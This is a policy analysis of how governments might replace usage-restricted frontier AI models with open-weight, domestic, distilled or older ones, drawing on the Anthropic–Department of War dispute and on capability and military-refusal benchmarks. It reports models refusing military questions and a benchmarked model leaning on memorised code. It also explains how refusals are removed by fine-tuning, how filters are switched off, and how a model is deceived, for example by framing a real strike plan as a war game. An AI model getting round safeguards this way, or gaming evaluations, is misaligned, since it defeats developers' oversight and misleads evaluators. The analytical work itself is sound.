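# How States Can Replace Restrained Frontier AI with Less Restrained Domestic, Open or Older Models

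## Restrained models and the substitutes open to a state

Armed forces and intelligence agencies use large language models to analyse reports, plan operations and write software. These AI systems produce text, code and commands in response to written instructions. Some of the companies that build the most capable models limit what their customers, including governments, may do with them. A government planning an operation may therefore be unable to get the help it wants from the best model available to it, but able to get it from a weaker one. It can go without the help, try to get the limits removed, or use the weaker model.

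A frontier model is one of the most capable AI models at a given date. Restraint means anything that stops a model from serving a use its developer rules out. A substitute is a model that a state uses in place of a restrained one because it will do what the restrained one won't. How much restraint changes what states do depends heavily on how good the substitutes are. If a frontier model refuses to help plan an invasion, but a model half a year behind can plan it almost as well, the refusal hinders the invader very little. If the weaker model plans it badly, the invader has a reason to care about the frontier developer's terms.

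The fullest public record of such a choice comes from the United States. In March 2026 the Defense Department, also called the Department of War since 2025, excluded Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, after the company kept two limits in its contract. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists the litigation as ongoing in November 2026. The court papers are useful beyond this dispute because they show where a developer's limits are and who controls them.

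### Weights, and the place where a model runs

A language model consists mostly of weights, which *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) describes as the numerical parameters that define a model's behaviour by adjusting how it prioritises different parts of its input. Training sets the weights, at great expense. Running the trained model takes only the weights, some software and suitable chips, so whoever has a copy of the weights can run the model without its developer.

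Most customers use a frontier model through hosted access, without holding a copy of it. The weights stay on servers that the developer or a cloud company controls, and the customer sends requests over a network. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) describes this as the usual way of releasing a closed model. The host can inspect each request, block it, close the account, or replace the model with a newer one.

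An agency with secrets to protect may want a copy on its own closed network instead, and the developer then loses most of that control. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) describes this arrangement for Claude Gov, the version of Claude for national security users. Anthropic hands the model to the Department or one of its main contractors and has no further part in the deployment. It cannot see the prompts, and it cannot access, alter or shut down the copy. The copy is static, so to change it Anthropic has to train a whole new model, which the Department and outside cloud providers test before they approve it for use. Much of this account comes from a declaration by Anthropic's head of public sector, but the government did not rebut it. A senior official had told the court on March 17 that Anthropic might shut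 off or alter Claude during an operation, but he did not repeat the claim in his next declaration, a week later.

### Three forms of restraint

The court's order describes three layers of protection on the commercial version of Claude, and the same division works for other developers' models.

Developers train a model to refuse certain requests by rewarding it for declining them. This behavior is stored in the model's weights, so it remains wherever the weights are copied, including onto a closed network. The developer can remove it only by further training, which in Claude's case means a replacement model and another round of government testing. Anyone else who can retrain the weights can also remove it through fine-tuning, a short course of extra training on new examples. According to Özcan and colleagues, fine-tuning can alter a model's outputs with minimal cost and effort. A state with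 a vendor's model on its own network may still lack this option, since a contractor may run the copy and the contract may forbid retraining.

Provider-side filters and monitoring are software separate from the model, so whoever runs the servers can switch them off about as fast as they can change a setting. On commercial Claude, they detect in real time activity that Anthropic considers harmful, and sometimes stop it. Claude Gov has a reduced version that records a risk score for each prompt but cannot block anything, and Anthropic cannot read the scores. By the time Axios published *Pentagon-Anthropic battle pushes other AI labs into major dilemma*, OpenAI, Google and Elon Musk's xAI had gone further and lifted their ordinary safeguards for the Department's unclassified systems.

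These technical layers can block work that the developer never meant to prohibit. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to let the agency use the model for its work. PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026) mentions further refusals involving threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. The article is partisan and at one point wrongly says the dissenting judge wrote the majority opinion, so its summary of the record warrants some caution.

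The third form is contract terms, which are only promises. As of January 2026, the usage policy for the Department's work permitted analysis of foreign intelligence, offensive cyber operations and certain intelligence collection, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. The developer can lift such a term with a signature as soon as it agrees to, and the state can break it without the developer's agreement. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California called the policy "a purely contractual limit" that Anthropic has no technical means of enforcing and cannot directly monitor. Anonymous sources had earlier given Axios opposite accounts of how much Anthropic could see, and the court's finding supports the source who doubted that it could see much.

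A government might fight over a clause that it could break unnoticed, probably in part because its lawyers and contractors do not break contracts lightly. Another reason is that the government will need the next version of the model, which the developer could train to refuse what the clause forbids. The D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court that upheld the exclusion, reasoned that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour each time it trains a new version, and that the Department "cannot utilize AI systems that remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), a note by the law firm Steptoe, adds that the Department feared loss of life if a model refused to cooperate during active operations.

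### Five kinds of substitute

The quickest replacement is usually a rival vendor's frontier model on looser terms. Secretary of Defense Pete Hegseth told Anthropic in February 2026 that the Department had many other vendors, and a source told Axios that xAI had already accepted "all lawful use" at any level of classification. The state may lose little capability by switching, but it loses continuity. Claude was then the only model on the military's classified systems, and a senior official conceded that replacing it would be massively disruptive. The state also remains dependent on a company that could later set limits of its own.

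An open-weight model is one whose parameters anyone can download, run and modify. None of the three forms of restraint works well on such a model. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes external safeguards such as content filters as trivial to disable on open-weight models. Developers can train these models to refuse requests, as they do closed ones, but *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) finds the refusals much easier to remove when the weights are public. Licence terms also have a poor record. Özcan and colleagues cite allegations that Meta's open-weight models were used for Chinese military purposes although the licence prohibited it. A state that switches to an open-weight model gives up some months of progress, since these models trail the frontier, and must do the work that the vendor's engineers did before.

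A domestically trained model is one that a state, or a company under its direction, builds at home. The government decides which requests the model is trained to refuse. Building it takes money, chips and skilled people that the state could have used elsewhere, and in most countries the result is still weaker than a model the state could have rented. A domestic model can also be restrained, as is the case with Claude, which is a domestic model for the United States.

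A state can also obtain a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger model to acquire some of its ability. The state goes without the rest of that ability, and it needs access to the stronger model while it collects outputs. If the stronger model is itself restrained, its refusals leave no answers to train on, so the distilled model has to learn the forbidden skill from related tasks that the developer allows.

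Finally, a state can keep an older version of a model it already has. It must hold the weights to do this, since a host can retire a hosted model at any time. Limits that the developer adds to later versions do not affect a retained copy, which has some value to a customer that distrusts the developer. The government's lawyer warned the appeals court of a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026). However, the state forgoes every improvement made since, and the court was told at the same hearing that AI three months on would be "totally different from the AI of today." An older version also keeps the refusals that its developer trained into it, so it helps only if those were looser than the current version's or if the new restraint lies outside the weights.

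A state may well use more than one of these substitutes. It can also keep using the restrained model for the tasks that model will do and send only the rest to a substitute, if its own security rules and the developer's terms allow both.

### Pressure and deception

Two other responses to restraint leave the state with the stronger model, and so involve no loss of capability.

A state can respond to a restrained model by pressuring its developer instead of replacing the model. In February 2026 Hegseth threatened to bar Anthropic as a supply chain risk or to use the Defense Production Act, which he said might compel the company to provide its services without the restrictions. Anthropic's chief executive, Amodei (2026), objected in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that the threats contradicted each other, because one treated Claude as a danger and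 the other as essential. Compulsion makes most sense for a state that has no good substitute. A state that has one can credibly threaten to leave, so pressure and replacement are separate in principle but often appear together in a negotiation.

The other is to mislead the model about the facts. An officer might present a real strike plan as a war game, or break a forbidden task into pieces that each look harmless. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* notes that open and closed models alike are vulnerable to prompts that draw out behaviour their developers tried to prevent. Deception can defeat trained refusals and filters. A contract still forbids the use whatever the model was told, though the developer has little chance of finding out on a closed network. Long operations are probably harder to disguise than single questions, because the model needs true information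 to do the work well.

### What a restraint rules out

Models are restrained to different degrees, and the degree depends on the task. OpenAI had lifted its ordinary safeguards on unclassified systems, yet Axios reported that OpenAI's bid in a Pentagon contest for autonomous drone software covered only the translation of voice commands into digital instructions, and excluded drone control, weapon integration and target selection. A model offered on those terms could replace Claude for much office work but not for building a drone swarm.

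Even "all lawful use" is a limit on paper, because it excludes unlawful uses, but how much it excludes is open to dispute. Astral Codex Ten's *All Lawful Use*, a blog commentary that draws on readers' research into national security law, argues that the Department can change many of the relevant rules whenever it wants. OpenAI's national security lead replied, in effect, that the company meant the law as it stood when the parties signed. On that reading, a later change in the rules would not widen what the model may do. Otherwise, the Department could loosen the restraint on its own use by changing the rules.

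A restraint against aggression is also much narrower than a refusal of military work. In 1974 the United Nations General Assembly defined aggression, in essence, as a state's use of armed force against the sovereignty, territorial integrity or political independence of another state. That definition does not cover defending a country, analysing foreign intelligence or securing military networks, so a developer could support all three and still refuse to help start a war.

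Anthropic's two limits are different again. Amodei ruled out mass domestic surveillance and, while models remain too unreliable, fully autonomous weapons. He listed intelligence analysis, operational planning and cyber operations among the uses the company already supported, and called partially autonomous weapons vital to the defence of democracy. Anthropic's *Statement on the comments from Secretary of War Pete Hegseth* (2026) repeated that the company supports all other lawful national security uses. Neither exception mentions aggression, so an army that kept humans in charge of targeting could use Claude to plan the invasion of a neighbour without breaching either. Only the condition that uses be lawful would rule out that use.

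A limit on aggression alone would be harder to build than a ban on all military work or on one type of weapon. A model can often recognise a military request from its wording, but a fuel schedule or a map of bridges doesn't show whether an army is attacking or defending. The model usually has to rely on what the customer says the work is for. A ban on all military work is easier to apply, but it turns away states that only want to defend themselves and sends all of their military work to substitutes. A limit on aggression would leave a state with much less reason to switch, though it would also give the state a much stronger motive to lie about its purpose.

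## How the capability gap is measured and how wide it is

The capability a state loses by switching depends on the substitute. Researchers have mostly measured open-weight models, which are the easiest to obtain and test, and nearly all published figures compare the best of these with the best closed models. Chinese companies make many of the leading open-weight models, so for China these figures also apply to a domestic option.

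### Months, index points and odds

People usually state the gap as a lag, meaning the number of months since the best closed model was last no better than the open-weight model. A lag in months is easy to grasp, but the difference in capability it represents depends on how fast the field was moving, so a six-month lag in a slow year may matter less to a user than a two-month lag in a fast one.

The capability gap can be measured in points on an index. A single benchmark (a standard set of tasks on which models get a score) doesn't stay useful for long, because models soon get nearly full marks and later ones can't score much higher. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, therefore combines each model's scores from many benchmarks into one number on its Epoch Capabilities Index. OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, has 150 points, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026, has 158. Epoch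 AI finds that the best score has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, so one point equals a little under a month of progress at the frontier.

Odds come closer to what a user would notice. CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026), by the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, uses them to rate an open-weight model from the Beijing company Z.ai. The method, item response theory, comes from the testing of students. Each model has an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and the model solves the task with probability

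p = 1 / (1 + e^(δ − θ)).

The odds of success, p / (1 − p), then equal e^(θ − δ). Dividing one model's odds by another's on the same task cancels the difficulty, so a given gap in ability multiplies the odds by the same factor on every task. CAISI sets its scale so that a 400-point gap multiplies the odds by 10. A gap of G points therefore multiplies them by 10^(G/400), which is about 1.8 for 100 points and 3.2 for 200.

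How much a stronger model improves the success rate depends on the weaker model's rate. If the weaker model solves a task 50% of the time, a model 400 points stronger solves it 91% of the time. If the weaker model succeeds 90% of the time, the stronger one reaches 99%, and a user might not notice the difference. If the weaker model succeeds 1% of the time, the stronger one reaches only about 9%.

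### How far open-weight models lag

Epoch AI's main estimate covers January 1 to May 28, 2026. For each day, Epoch took the open-weight model with the highest index score and found the most recent date on which the best model of any kind was not significantly better than that model. The lag averaged four months, and the gap in scores averaged 8 points, with a 90% confidence interval of 7 to 11 points. For January 2023 to October 2025, Epoch had found a lag of three months and a gap of about 7 points.

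The four-month estimate favors the open models. Epoch recalculated the index on many random resamples of the benchmark scores and counted an open model as having caught up if it came out ahead in as few as 5% of them. If the open model's central estimate has to be higher, the lag grows to six months. For example, Kimi K2.6, which the Chinese company Moonshot released with open weights in April 2026, scored 151.6. Google's Gemini 3 Pro had scored 153.5 five months earlier, but the margins of error overlap so much that the 5% rule may well treat the two as level. The 8-point gap between open models and the frontier also suggests a lag longer than four months, since the frontier rises 14 points a year and takes about seven months to gain 8.

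CAISI's overall estimate agrees with the stricter reading. CAISI fitted its scale to the results of 35 AI models on 15 benchmarks and placed GLM-5.2, released on June 16, 2026, level with OpenAI's GPT-5.2 from December 2025, a lag of six months. On cyber tasks alone, it placed GLM-5.2 level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, which was released four months earlier.

*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* reports two sets of tests by the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), both limited to cyber skills. The larger set has 70 narrow tasks in fields such as reverse engineering, web exploitation and cryptography. Eighteen of them suit a technical person who knows little about security, and eight require ten or more years of experience. Each model had five attempts per task and could use up to 2.5 million tokens (the word fragments that models read and write) per attempt.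 GLM-5.2, a Chinese open-weight model, performed about as well as the best closed models from four months earlier, at every level of difficulty. DeepSeek V4-Pro, also Chinese and open-weight, was five months behind.

AISI also let the models attack simulated company networks without human help. One of these, "The Last Ones", takes 32 successive steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete it. GLM-5.2 got as far as Claude Opus 4.5, which was released almost seven months earlier. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not at the cyber frontier even when new. AISI treats these results as weaker evidence because it has only a few such networks. When a model stalls, AISI also can't tell whether it lacked the hacking skill for that step or the ability to keep a long plan going. For a state,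 the difference probably matters little, since a real operation needs both.

On AISI's tests, the gap has narrowed to between 4 and 7 months, down from 6 to 10 months for open models released between January and September 2025. Epoch's average lag grew slightly. Small changes are hard to compare because the two organisations measure the lag differently. AISI counts back to the release of the closed model that the open one matches. Epoch counts back to the day a significantly better model surpassed that level, which gives a shorter lag for the same pair. Epoch's average also includes the weeks between open releases, when the lag grows, whereas AISI measures the lag on the day the open model comes out.

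Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026), analysts at the research firm SemiAnalysis, argue in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that the time open models need to catch up halves with each generation. They divide the history of language models into three eras and use different benchmarks for each. Open models took 8.5 months to match the first reasoning model, OpenAI's o1-preview. In the current era of agents, which carry out long tasks with software tools, they took 4.8 months to match Claude Opus 4.5 and 6 months to match GPT-5.2. Those two intervals are 56% and 71% of the earlier one, so "halves" overstates the decline, and three eras are little evidence for a trend.

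### The same two models on different tasks

GLM-5.2 isn't six months behind on everything. CAISI tested it on the same benchmarks as Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from April 2026 that brought one of the largest jumps in cyber capability AISI has observed. The table gives their scores in percent. The last column, calculated from those scores, is Mythos Preview's odds of success divided by GLM-5.2's.

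| Benchmark | Task | GLM-5.2 | Mythos Preview | Odds factor |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Graduate-level science questions | 91.4 | 92.9 | 1.2 |
| FrontierScience | Science olympiad problems | 74.5 | 83.0 | 1.7 |
| SWE-Bench Verified | Fixing reported faults in real software | 75.3 | 89.6 | 2.8 |
| CTF-Archive | Hard hacking puzzles | 39.3 | 65.6 | 2.9 |
| ExploitBench | Building attacks on the Chrome browser's code engine | 21.4 | 57.2 | 4.9 |
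| PortBench | Rewriting a program in another language | 41.7 | 80.1 | 5.6 |

On GPQA Diamond the difference is within the margin of error, and on one of CAISI's three mathematics benchmarks GLM-5.2 scored slightly higher. The factors are rough because several benchmarks give partial credit and because averaging over easy and hard tasks tends to shrink a gap in odds. Even so, a range from 1.2 to 5.6 doesn't fit CAISI's statistical model, which assumes the same factor for every task. CAISI chose that model because it is simple and predicts results well, but the single score it produces is an average that would change with a different mix of benchmarks.

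Some of the near-ties come from benchmarks that are now too easy to distinguish the models, as when both answer more than 90% of the questions correctly. The wide gaps are on longer tasks, where the model has to build something that runs and an early mistake can spoil everything after it. GLM-5.2 would be almost as useful as Mythos Preview to a ministry that wants technical questions answered, but much less useful to an agency that wants a model to write working attacks unaided.

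### What a few months are worth

One way to quantify the effect of a lag is to compare the length of task each model can finish, measured by how long a skilled person would need. If this length doubles every four months, a model that lags the frontier by L months can finish tasks shorter by a factor of 2^(L/4), which is 2 for a four-month lag and about 3.4 for a seven-month lag. If the frontier model can finish a 16-hour task, a model four months behind can finish an 8-hour task, and a model seven months behind can finish a task of just under 5 hours.

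This calculation extrapolates a trend, and the result is sensitive to the doubling time. If the length doubled every seven months instead, the same two lags would give factors of about 1.5 and 2. Progress also comes in jumps, and a lag that spans a jump leaves a wider capability gap than the average rate suggests. GLM-5.2 came out two months after the jumps of April 2026. On "The Last Ones" it reached step 11 on average, while the most cyber-capable American models reached step 28.5, according to the *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026).

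Lower prices offset some of the capability gap. AISI gave every model the same number of tokens, and at listed prices a full run on a simulated network cost about $85 with Opus 4.5, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A state could therefore give a weaker model more attempts for the same money. Extra attempts help when failure has no consequences and success is easy to recognise, as in a search for software flaws, but they help much less in an operation that can be tried only once.

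### Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3

Two stronger open-weight models followed in the summer of 2026. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, and the joint British and American assessment found it better than GLM-5.2 but well short of the frontier. It scored 32% on ExploitBench, against 24% for GLM-5.2, and reached step 17 of "The Last Ones" on average. It completed the attack in one of ten attempts, while the two best closed models did so in six and seven. The most serious outcome on ExploitBench is arbitrary code execution, which lets the attacker run any program on the target. Kimi K3 achieved this on none of the 41 tasks, while the most cyber-capable models achieved it on 20 on average. UK AISI and CAISI call these results preliminary, and their overall cyber rating for Kimi K3 has a wide margin of error because it is based on ExploitBench alone.

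Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reported that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 on August 14 and held back the weights for two weeks to test and strengthen its safety controls. Z.ai's own figures, given in eWeek's *China’s Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity*, follow the same pattern as CAISI's table. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5% on CyberGym, which tests how well models detect vulnerabilities, while Anthropic's Mythos 5 scored 83.8%. On ExploitBench, GLM-5.3 scored 54.4% to Mythos 5's 78.0%, and in a six-hour test of attack development it finished 130 tasks to Mythos 5's 247.

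Outside tests of GLM-5.3 give somewhat different lags. *Anthropic's GLM-5.3 concerns put US-China, open AI debate back in focus* (Kumari, 2026) reports that Anthropic found the model built complete exploits in 50 of 410 attempts on ExploitBench, compared with 56 for Mythos Preview. AISI had cautioned in July that it could not predict from its figures whether open models would repeat Mythos Preview's jump. By this one measure, GLM-5.3 had nearly done so in about four months. The security company Irregular tested GLM-5.3 on 13 multi-stage attacks, and it completed three of them at least once. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) describes this as Irregular's best result for an open-weight model, and as part of a progression that Irregular first saw in GPT-5.2, which is about eight months older.

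In October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* put GLM-5.3 at 6 to 7 months behind the closed frontier on its index of cyber capability. An index is probably a better guide than a count of exploits on one benchmark. Anthropic also had a reason to stress GLM-5.3's strength, because it was arguing that the model is dangerous, and a reason to play it down, because the comparison puts a competitor's free model close to one of its own.

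### Whether the benchmarks understate the gap

The published lags would be too short if open models did better on benchmarks than in real use. This could happen through contamination, where a model has already seen the answers, or the material behind them, in training. Irregular asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. In roughly 80% of the successful runs examined, the model drew on code it had reconstructed from memory. In some of those runs, the remembered code only supported a finding the model had already made, so memory did not produce all of these successes. Irregular had also seen this behaviour in closed models. Contamination in both open and closed models makes all the scores less trustworthy, but it distorts the gap only if one group benefits more.

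Some of GLM-5.3's other results are hard to explain by memorization. Anthropic had researchers use it to search for unknown vulnerabilities, and in one session the model found several in a browser and chained them into an attack that could read files on the victim's computer. But people were working alongside it, so the session is weaker evidence of what the model could do alone.

Stronger evidence that one side benefits more comes from private benchmarks, whose tasks developers can't see. Epoch says that open-weight models tend to do worse on these than closed models do, plausibly because their developers tune harder for the public ones. For example, Z.ai claimed that GLM-5.2's coding ability lay roughly between Claude Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8, but CAISI found that it scored significantly below the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, CAISI's own private benchmark. GPT-5.5's odds of success were 1.4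 times GLM-5.2's on the public SWE-Bench Verified and 5 times GLM-5.2's on PortBench.

Benchmark privacy can't explain the whole difference, because ExploitBench is public and the gap there is nearly as wide as on PortBench. Both require long, exact work, and open models may be weaker at that. PortBench and SWE-Bench Verified differ in the kind of task as well as in secrecy, so comparing them can't separate the two causes. Whatever the cause, open models look better on well-used benchmarks than on newer or harder ones. Open models trail by about seven months on Epoch's test of whether models can follow IKEA furniture assembly from photographs, a skill that few developers are likely to have trained for.

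Public benchmarks probably understate the gap, and anecdotal evidence from daily work also supports this. Kimi K3 scored higher than Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on a composite that Cloutier and colleagues built from four benchmarks of coding, research and office tasks, but they still prefer Fable for their own work. They attribute this partly to the better software around Fable and largely to benchmarks being an imperfect proxy for real work. A planner would be safer assuming a gap of six or seven months than four.

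Closed developers also have unreleased models that no public index includes. According to Cloutier and colleagues, OpenAI finished training GPT-4 and released it 218 days later. They assume that Anthropic finished training Mythos in mid-February 2026, which would be 114 days before the release of Fable. A government with early access to such models would fall back several months further than the published lag if it switched to an open substitute. The gap can also be smaller than the published lag, because Z.ai had GLM-5.3 before anyone could download it, and a state with enough influence over its own companies need not wait for the public release.

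Weak elicitation, by contrast, can make the gap look wider than it is. Elicitation means the prompts, settings and surrounding software that a tester uses to get the best out of a model. AISI made no special effort for the open models and says it probably underestimates them slightly as a result. CAISI used a prompt that Z.ai supplied for the mathematics benchmarks, and without it GLM-5.2's scores were 5 to 10% lower. Official testers also got different results for GLM-5.2 on ExploitBench, with 21.4% in CAISI's July assessment and 24% in the joint assessment. A state that depended on a substitute would have good reason to spend months tuning it, which the testers did not do.

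The testers also removed some restraint from the closed models before comparing them. CAISI switched off the provider-side filters on Mythos Preview, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 for its capability tests, and the joint assessment did the same with the American models. The reported gaps are therefore measured against frontier models with only their trained refusals left. The ordinary versions still have the filters, so a customer would find them less useful than the tested versions on tasks that trigger those filters.

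## What restraint costs the state that uses the model

Restraint costs a state the work that it wanted done and that the model won't do. The refused share expresses this loss as a fraction of all the work the state wants from a model, weighted by value. If task i is worth v_i to the state, and restraint stops the model from doing it with probability q_i, then

refused share = Σ v_i q_i / Σ v_i,

where both sums run over every task the state has in mind.

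Weighting requests by value matters because refusals cluster on certain kinds of work. Suppose an agency sends a model 10,000 requests a month. Of these, 9,900 are office work worth one unit each, and 100 are about choosing targets and worth 50 units each. If the model refuses all the targeting requests, it refuses only 1% of the requests, but they account for 34% of the total value.

The same limit affects some governments more than others. If a developer forbids only aggression, a government that uses AI to run hospitals and guard its coast loses nothing, so it has no reason to give up even a month of progress to escape the limit. A government preparing to invade its neighbour may lose the work it values most. Whether a government would switch therefore depends on what it wants to use AI for, as well as on the clause in its contract.

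The share of requests a model refuses can rise while the contract stays the same. An army at peace mostly wants help with logistics and paperwork and may run into a limit on targeting once a month, but at war it could run into that limit every hour. A defence ministry choosing a supplier therefore has to estimate what share of its requests the model would refuse in a future war.

### Two measurements of refusal

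Two groups have measured how often models refuse military questions, and their results seem to conflict. FitzGerald, Bates and colleagues put 221 questions to 31 public models in *Measuring and Eliminating Refusals in Military Large Language Models* (2026). US Army veterans, one with 20 years in the Special Forces, wrote the questions without AI help. A program searched each reply for phrases such as "I can't", and a second model sorted the replies containing one into refusals, deflections (generic or evasive answers) and admissions of ignorance. The group counted blank replies separately, since these probably come from provider-side filters. The table shows the percentages for ten of the models and omits admissions of ignorance, which were all below 1%.

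| Model | Weights | Answered | Deflected | Blank | Refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek R1 | Open | 66.7 | 6.2 | 1.4 | 25.8 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, no reasoning | Closed | 58.1 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 41.6 |
| Claude 4.5 Sonnet | Closed | 46.6 | 6.5 | 12.8 | 33.5 |
| Claude 4.5 Opus | Closed | 39.2 | 12.8 | 2.1 | 45.1 |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | Open | 22.3 | 3.8 | 0.3 | 73.5 |
| Grok 4.1 Fast, reasoning | Closed | 16.6 | 0.2 | 0.0 | 83.3 |
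| MiniMax M2 | Open | 8.7 | 21.3 | 0.0 | 69.7 |
| GPT-5.2 | Closed | 4.2 | 0.6 | 0.0 | 95.2 |
| gpt-oss-120b | Open | 2.9 | 0.3 | 0.0 | 96.7 |
| GPT-5 Nano | Closed | 1.5 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 97.3 |

*ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) found almost no refusals when it tested 21 models on 519 multiple-choice questions based on US military texts about the law of war, the rules of engagement and professional ethics. Qwen 3 Next 80B refused the most questions, nine (1.7%). DeepSeek R1 refused seven, and most of the models refused none.

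GPT-5 Mini answered 3.5% of the veterans' questions but refused none of the 519 in ARMOR 2025, so the difference must come from the questions and how the researchers asked them. FitzGerald and colleagues wanted questions that were realistic, common and likely to be refused, which left out most of the everyday work that any model would do.

The ARMOR questions test knowledge of the rules. One describes a strike that would probably kill 15 civilians and offers three versions of the rule on civilian harm. The correct version allows the attack only if the harm isn't excessive compared with the military advantage and the attackers take feasible precautions. A model can pick that answer without helping anyone carry out a strike. Johns and colleagues also checked every question by hand to keep out violent content, so that keywords wouldn't set off safety filters.

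Neither result gives the share of requests refused, and the answer rate varies a good deal even between similar sets of questions. FitzGerald and colleagues had other models write 1,500 variations on the veterans' questions. DeepSeek R1's answer rate rose from 66.7% on the original questions to 86.7% on the variations, Claude 4.5 Opus's from 39.2% to 53.7%, and GPT-5.2's from 4.2% to 15.9%. Models that answered more of one set nearly always answered more of the other, with a correlation above 0.9. The study is therefore better evidence of which models are stricter than of how much work an army would lose.

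Neither study estimates what share of an army's requests resemble the veterans' questions. If that share is s and the rest resemble the questions in ARMOR 2025, GPT-5 Mini would fail to answer 0.965 × s of all requests, which is about 2% if s is 2% and 19% if s is 20%. Counting every request as equally valuable probably understates the cost, since Johns and colleagues report that refusals tended to fall on high-consequence subjects, such as when troops may engage a target and how they must treat detainees.

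### How far to trust the refusal rates

FitzGerald and colleagues work for EdgeRunner AI, which sells military models and benefits if public models seem too restrictive for military use. The veterans' questions are not public, so outsiders can't check how typical they are. The sorting of replies seems reliable because three judge models agreed with one another at least 98.6% of the time. But only replies containing a refusal phrase went to a judge. Evasive replies without one counted as answers, so the models may have been less helpful than the answer rates suggest. The rates also don't show whether the answers were correct.

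The tests used the public versions of the models. The developer of a public model can't tell whether a question about explosives comes from a soldier or a terrorist, so it has good reason to make the model refuse both. A developer that knows its customer is an army can relax these refusals, as several did for the Defense Department. The blank replies, 12.8% for Claude 4.5 Sonnet, would probably be the easiest to eliminate, because filters are separate from the model. An agency with a government version would probably get many more answers than the table shows.

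Some refusals also seem to be accidents. In ARMOR 2025, words such as "engage" and "hostile intent" apparently led some models to refuse questions about weapons control, and Qwen 3 Next 80B refused questions about the law of neutrality. A developer could fix such mistakes without giving up any limit it cares about. The model would then refuse a smaller share of requests, and a state would have less reason to switch to another one.

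Deflections are harder to deal with than refusals, because a user can take a refused question elsewhere but may not notice that a vague answer left out the important part. MiniMax M2 deflected 21.3% of the veterans' questions.

Wrong answers were a bigger problem than refusals on the ARMOR questions. Average accuracy ranged from 95.4% for GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 to 81.1% for Mistral 7B, a small open-weight model. A state that switched from GPT-4o to Mistral 7B would get about 14 more wrong answers per hundred questions, and it would avoid few refusals because GPT-4o refused almost no questions.

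### Open-weight models as shipped

The open-weight models in the table answered between 2.9% and 66.7% of the questions. The lowest, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, answered fewer than the company's closed GPT-5.2. A state that downloads an open-weight model gets whatever refusals the developer trained into it. Someone then has to remove them and test whether doing so made the model worse at other things.

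Training a model on military material doesn't necessarily remove its refusals. EdgeRunner's military version of the smaller gpt-oss-20b answered 3.0% of the veterans' questions, the same share as the original model.

Settings can matter as much as the choice of supplier. Grok 4.1 Fast answered 58.1% of the questions when it replied at once but only 16.6% when it reasoned first, perhaps because it compared the request with its developer's rules while reasoning. An army could get more answers by turning reasoning off, though it would probably lose accuracy on hard tasks.

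### Refusal of aggression

Neither study measures whether a model refuses to help with aggression. The veterans' questions cover work a soldier might do in any war, aggressive or defensive. The law of war and the rules of engagement mostly govern how troops fight, and they apply whichever side started the war.

Tests that ask a model to advise a government come closer. *Critical Foreign Policy Decisions (CFPD)-Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2025) tested seven models from 2024 on 400 scenarios. The researchers work at the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, and Scale AI, a company that tests models and supplies training data. In one scenario, a state has declared a border treaty void because it considers the treaty unequal, but its neighbour treats the matter as settled. The disputed area holds key natural resources. The model can advise the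 state to accept the border or to occupy the area with troops, which would fit the General Assembly's definition of aggression.

The models seldom refused to answer in the two-option escalation scenarios. The highest refusal rate for any of the five main countries was just over 4%, for Claude 3.5 Sonnet advising Russia. Gemini 1.5 Pro, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2 72B recommended force more than half the time when advising the United States or Britain, but no model did so when advising China, India or Russia.

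Refusals were rarer still in a later test on nuclear policy. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (Jensen, Reynolds and colleagues, 2026) used 151 scenarios, with the country and wording varied to make 9,514 prompts. Eight models answered each prompt five times, and only six of the 380,560 responses were refusals. In the 76 scenarios about escalation, the models could recommend no escalation, or the threat or use of either conventional or nuclear force. They chose nuclear threats or use in between 8% of answers, for Baidu's ERNIE 4.5, and 23%, for GLM-4.7, a predecessor of GLM-5.2. Nearly all of these were threats, and nuclear use made up less than 2% of each model's answers.

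GPT-5.2 refused only one of its 47,570 prompts in this test, but it refused 95% of the veterans' questions. In the escalation scenarios it chose a nuclear threat 15% of the time. Its training evidently makes it refuse soldiers' practical questions far more often than abstract questions about nuclear war. Part of the contrast comes from the format, because the instructions told the model that it was an adviser and had to choose exactly one option, and the scenarios contained no technical details about weapons or tactics.

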